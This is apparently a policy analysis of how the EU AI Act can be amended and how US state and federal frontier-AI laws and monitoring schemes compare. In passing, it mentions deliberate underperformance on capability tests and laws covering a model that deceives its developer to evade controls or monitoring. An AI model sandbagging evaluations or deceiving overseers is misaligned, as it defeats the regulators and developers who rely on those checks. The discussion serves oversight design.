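artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* dates the article's application to December 2027, because it belongs to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. Yet Article 97 grants the power for five years from August 2024. On the site's reading, the Commission could use the power only in the last 20 months of that period, although the period renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. The uncertainty matters little in practice, since an earlier addition would have no effect until the high-risk rules start.

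The European Commission must assess every year whether the list in Annex III needs changing. Its first assessment, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on consultations with member states, 547 responses from companies and others, and 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor collected between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of the incidents deserved a closer look, and a third of those, or roughly 380, fell within the areas of Annex III. A considerable number did not clearly match any listed use.

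The Commission still proposed no additions. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, its own guidelines on them were unfinished, and most member states that responded thought it was too early for changes. It instead chose several uses to observe further, including companion chatbots, tenant screening, debt collection and a broader range of AI in critical infrastructure.

This caution is understandable, but it creates a circular problem. The Commission wants evidence of harm before it adds a use to the list, but providers have to report harm only from uses already on it. If a companion chatbot drives a user to self-harm, its provider generally has no duty under Article 73 to report the incident, so the Commission has to rely on the press to learn about it. The press summaries the Commission has relied on were often too short to show whether the Act covered an incident.

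The Commission also left hypothetical incidents out of its detailed analysis. That is sensible when deciding whether debt collection software belongs on the list, but it is a poor approach to AI whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because the evidence would arrive too late to prevent it.

### Changing which models count

Article 51(3), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 training operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement it with benchmarks and indicators. The Commission says it could change the number or add other thresholds. It can also update the criteria for designating individual models.

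The Commission can probably use these powers to keep up with technical progress. Suppose that better training methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, well below the present threshold. During the longest objection period, six months, the number of operations needed would fall by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The Commission could allow for that delay by setting the new threshold somewhat lower than current models require.

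A threshold based on tests would track capabilities more directly than the computing threshold does. The Commission might, for example, presume systemic risk if a model can complete a certain share of AI research tasks. Developers could then be tempted to make a model perform badly on the tests, so the computing threshold should remain as a second route to that presumption.

Changing the criteria brings more models under Article 55 but does not alter the duties in that article. The duties still apply only to models placed on the EU market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory is not covered, however low the threshold.

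### Rewriting the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is the easiest place to change what model providers monitor, because revising it would not need a vote in Parliament. A new version could require providers to count blocked attempts to exceed permissions, give every model version a verifiable label, and report on their strongest internal model as well as the ones they sell.

A revised Code would bind only the companies that agreed to it, and current signatories could refuse. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. The European Parliament and Council considered such approval unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect". Article 56(9) still allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, which gives the Office some leverage over reluctant companies. These rules could specify the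 duties in Articles 53 and 55 but could not extend them to companies the Act does not cover.

### When the law itself comes up for review

Anything beyond these powers needs legislation. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the dates by which the Commission must consider it:

| Deadline | Subject of the review |
|---|---|
| Every year | Uses in Annex III and prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2028 | New areas for Annex III, the supervision system, and the AI Office's powers and resources |
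| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement, again including the question of an agency |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules without moving these dates. On 2 August 2028, the rules for Annex III systems will have applied for only eight months, and those for Annex I systems will start to apply that day. The Commission will therefore have to judge the supervision of high-risk systems with almost no experience of it.

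A review obliges nobody to change the law, though legislation can move quickly when the institutions agree. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took more than three years. (An amendment that relieves companies of duties may also meet less resistance than one that adds them.)

To reach internal models, legislators could require any company that supplies a model with systemic risk in the EU to report on the most capable model it uses anywhere. The AI Office would have leverage over such a company because the company would have European revenue to lose. The requirement would not reach developers that sell nothing in Europe.

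The Commission can also narrow the regime. A new Article 2(13) requires it to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already protects people well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements for Annex I systems. It may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the rules on logs and corrective action. The duties to monitor and report, in Articles 72 and 73, fall outside that range and will remain, though the rules for the records they rely on may change.

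### Machinery as a test of legal transfer

Legislators can move monitoring duties into another law, as they did for machinery. They took machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime and, in return, told the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to an annex of the Machinery Regulation. These additions must reflect the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, and offer a consistent level of protection. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

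Suppose a factory uses a robot arm with an AI camera that stops the arm when someone reaches towards it. The workers change to grey gloves, the camera fails to recognise a worker's gloved hand, and the arm crushes it.

| What should happen | Under the AI Act directly | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer monitors its robots in use | Article 72 | The Commission must include it |
| The manufacturer keeps the logs it controls | Article 19 | The Commission must include it |
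| The factory suspends use and warns the manufacturer and the authority | Article 26(5) | Not on the Commission's list |
| The manufacturer reports the injury | Article 73 | The Commission must include it |
| The manufacturer corrects the same robots elsewhere | Article 20 | Not on the list, but machinery law has its own duty |
| A rights body obtains the documents | Article 77 | Not on the list |

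The most serious gap is in the factory's duties. Workplace safety law may require the factory to stop a dangerous machine, but the manufacturer also needs to learn that the gloves caused the failure. Without a duty on users to report this to the manufacturer, the transferred version of Article 72 would depend even more on contracts than the original does.

The annex is also an awkward place for these duties. It lists health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines, such as guards and emergency stops, whereas a company must monitor and report for years after building a machine. The Commission will have to write these duties as design and construction requirements, and a manufacturer might later dispute whether a reporting deadline belongs in the annex.

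Infringements of rights fit even less well under a power to add "health and safety requirements". If the robot started only after a camera recognised a trained operator, and the camera often failed to recognise workers with dark skin, some workers would lose shifts but nobody would be injured. Article 73 could cover that as discrimination, but the power to add requirements might not.

The transfer also has advantages. Machinery inspectors know how presses and robots injure people, and after an accident, a manufacturer can deal with one authority instead of two. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The Commission's duty is also stronger than in aviation, where it only has to take the AI Act's technical requirements "into account". The aviation instruction does not mention Articles 72 and 73, but the omission matters less there because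 aviation already has a good reporting system.

A country that copies only Articles 72 and 73 would leave out the provisions they rely on, which cover deployers' duties, the definition of a serious incident, the duty to correct faults and the authority's powers. For monitoring to work, legislators have to copy these provisions too or check that the country's own law has equivalents.

### State laws that begin with the developer

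California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Both impose duties on companies that train such models, whether or not they sell them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Similar | Supplying a model with systemic risk in the EU, for companies that signed |
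| What companies disclose | A public safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents | A public safety framework and incident reports | Model Reports and serious incident reports |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
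| Power to stop use | None; fines of up to $1 million | None; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations | Restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company's own summary is weak evidence, but the requirement does address internal use, the activity that EU law covers least clearly.

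The state laws define an incident narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they generally require actual harm such as death or injury, except when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

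The definition in an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm, but it left out deception. A good definition would cover both deception and near misses.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

The same draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its sponsors replaced it in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the new bill's audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments that vary with a developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this version would still have taken precedence over new state laws on those subjects.

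By December there were three main bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
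| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the company | Government safety standards, checked before internal or external use |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling the gap left by the EU's market trigger. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The government could begin issuing emergency orders to halt models almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, evaluators might not be in place until the middle of 2028.

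Meanwhile, the White House relies on a voluntary accord it signed with companies in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is moving much faster than any of the bills. But a company can break its promises under the accord without breaking the law, and the auditors it hires cannot order it to stop using a model.

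### Influence or resemblance

The machinery transfer is a documented case of influence, because the legislators name the articles that the Commission must reproduce, though here the EU is copying its own law. There appears to be no public evidence that American legislators took their monitoring rules from Article 72 or the Code of Practice.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents matches the general limit in Article 73 of the AI Act. Neither similarity proves that the AI Act had an influence, since some companies published frameworks before any law required them, and regulators used 15-day limits for medical devices long before the Act.

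American politics is a simpler explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the states' emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that relied more on liability. The state laws also differ from the EU's in vocabulary and in what triggers them. European rules may still affect American practice, because a company that has to write a safety framework for the EU can publish much the same one in California. That would influence companies rather than legislators, and the effect would be hard to separate from what the companies were already doing.

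### Connecting use to harm

Under most of these laws, each authority receives separate reports from separate companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments connect three kinds of data. Model suppliers would disclose how much people use their models and in which industries. Application developers would disclose what people use their products for and which tools the AI can operate. Governments would then match this information with data on incidents and wider effects on society.

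CV screening shows what this could add. Suppose 40 screening tools each handle 500,000 applications a year. Twenty of them run on the same general-purpose model and receive three complaints of discrimination each, while the other 20 receive one each. A tool that averages one complaint will receive three or more by chance about 8% of the time, so no single tool stands out.

The 20 tools on the shared model have 60 complaints and the others have 20, for the same number of applications. If the model made no difference and the complaints were independent, the chance that 60 or more of the 80 complaints would involve the shared model would be about four in a million. The applicants or employers might also differ between the two groups, so the pattern would not prove that the model discriminates. But an authority could use the pattern to decide where to investigate, and only someone who knew which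 model each tool used could find it.

Stein and colleagues suggest starting cheaply with public reports, then adding an ombudsman for complaints or mandatory reporting of major incidents. Companies could also supply data voluntarily, as payment firms do to Britain's statistics office. But the government might then learn only about the most cooperative companies, which is the main argument for a legal duty.

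They also identify serious obstacles. People type private matters into chatbots, competitors could exploit detailed usage figures, and criminals could learn from incident reports. Industry-funded monitoring may be poor, and models that people run on their own computers are hard to include. Reporting totals by industry would avoid some of the privacy problems, but it would not make those models easier to include.

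Stein and colleagues cite transport accident boards as evidence that monitoring can work. They credit the boards with sharply reducing deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard correction follows. Both examples suggest that a database achieves little in a country without the staff to act on it.

Parts of the proposal now exist. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office receives Model Reports, and the Commission's incident form for these models has a field for the model involved. But no government appears to have connected data on use, applications and harm in a single system. Stein and colleagues say Article 72 already requires companies to report performance figures, but it only requires them to collect the figures.

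### Who should do the watching

Monitoring through provider reports costs the least and is the only design that can cover thousands of products, but it depends on the provider's honesty and attention. Reports combined with occasional undercover tests may be enough for a recruitment tool, but when a model could help cause a catastrophe, an authority needs some way to see the evidence behind the report.

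Standing access would give inspectors that evidence. They could examine models that never reach the market, read results a company left out of its summary, and ask engineers what worries them. METR's staff already do something similar at Anthropic, but their access depends on the company's consent. A law would let inspectors stay even if the company found their findings inconvenient.

The small number of companies makes government assessment feasible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. Ten inspectors at each laboratory would total 50, more than the 36 people who worked in the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models in July. The institute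 also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment has force only if the agency can keep up with every release.

Supporters of private verifiers think the state will fall behind. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, calls for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could attract experts whom a government cannot afford. But it could also reward the verifier that gives the easiest approval, unless an authority assigns the verifiers or makes them liable for what they miss.

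Inspectors also create risks, since each person with access to a model is another person a spy can bribe or deceive. Inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its assumptions, and a government that is first to learn of new cyber capabilities may want to use them. Rotating staff and keeping inspectors separate from the intelligence services would reduce these risks. The case for standing access is still strong for a handful of developers, but it is weak for the many firms that sell ordinary high-risk systems.

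An international body could do either of two quite different jobs, the easier of which is pooling reports. The World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme already does this with suspected side effects from more than 150 countries. If a medicine harms one user in 100,000, a country with 50,000 users should expect half a case, too few for it to detect the problem, while forty such countries together should expect 20. An AI body could do the same for rare failures of a model that people use worldwide, if countries agreed on definitions and companies identified their model versions.

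International inspection would be harder to set up than a system for pooling incident reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, where they can measure and seal the material. An AI model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original, and a computer centre training a dangerous model may look much like one doing other work. The countries with the leading developers would also have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable laboratories. If they agreed, an inspectorate would be worth having, because a national regulator can do little about a reckless developer abroad. Countries would need far less trust to create a body that only pools reports, and they could start with the incident reports they already require.
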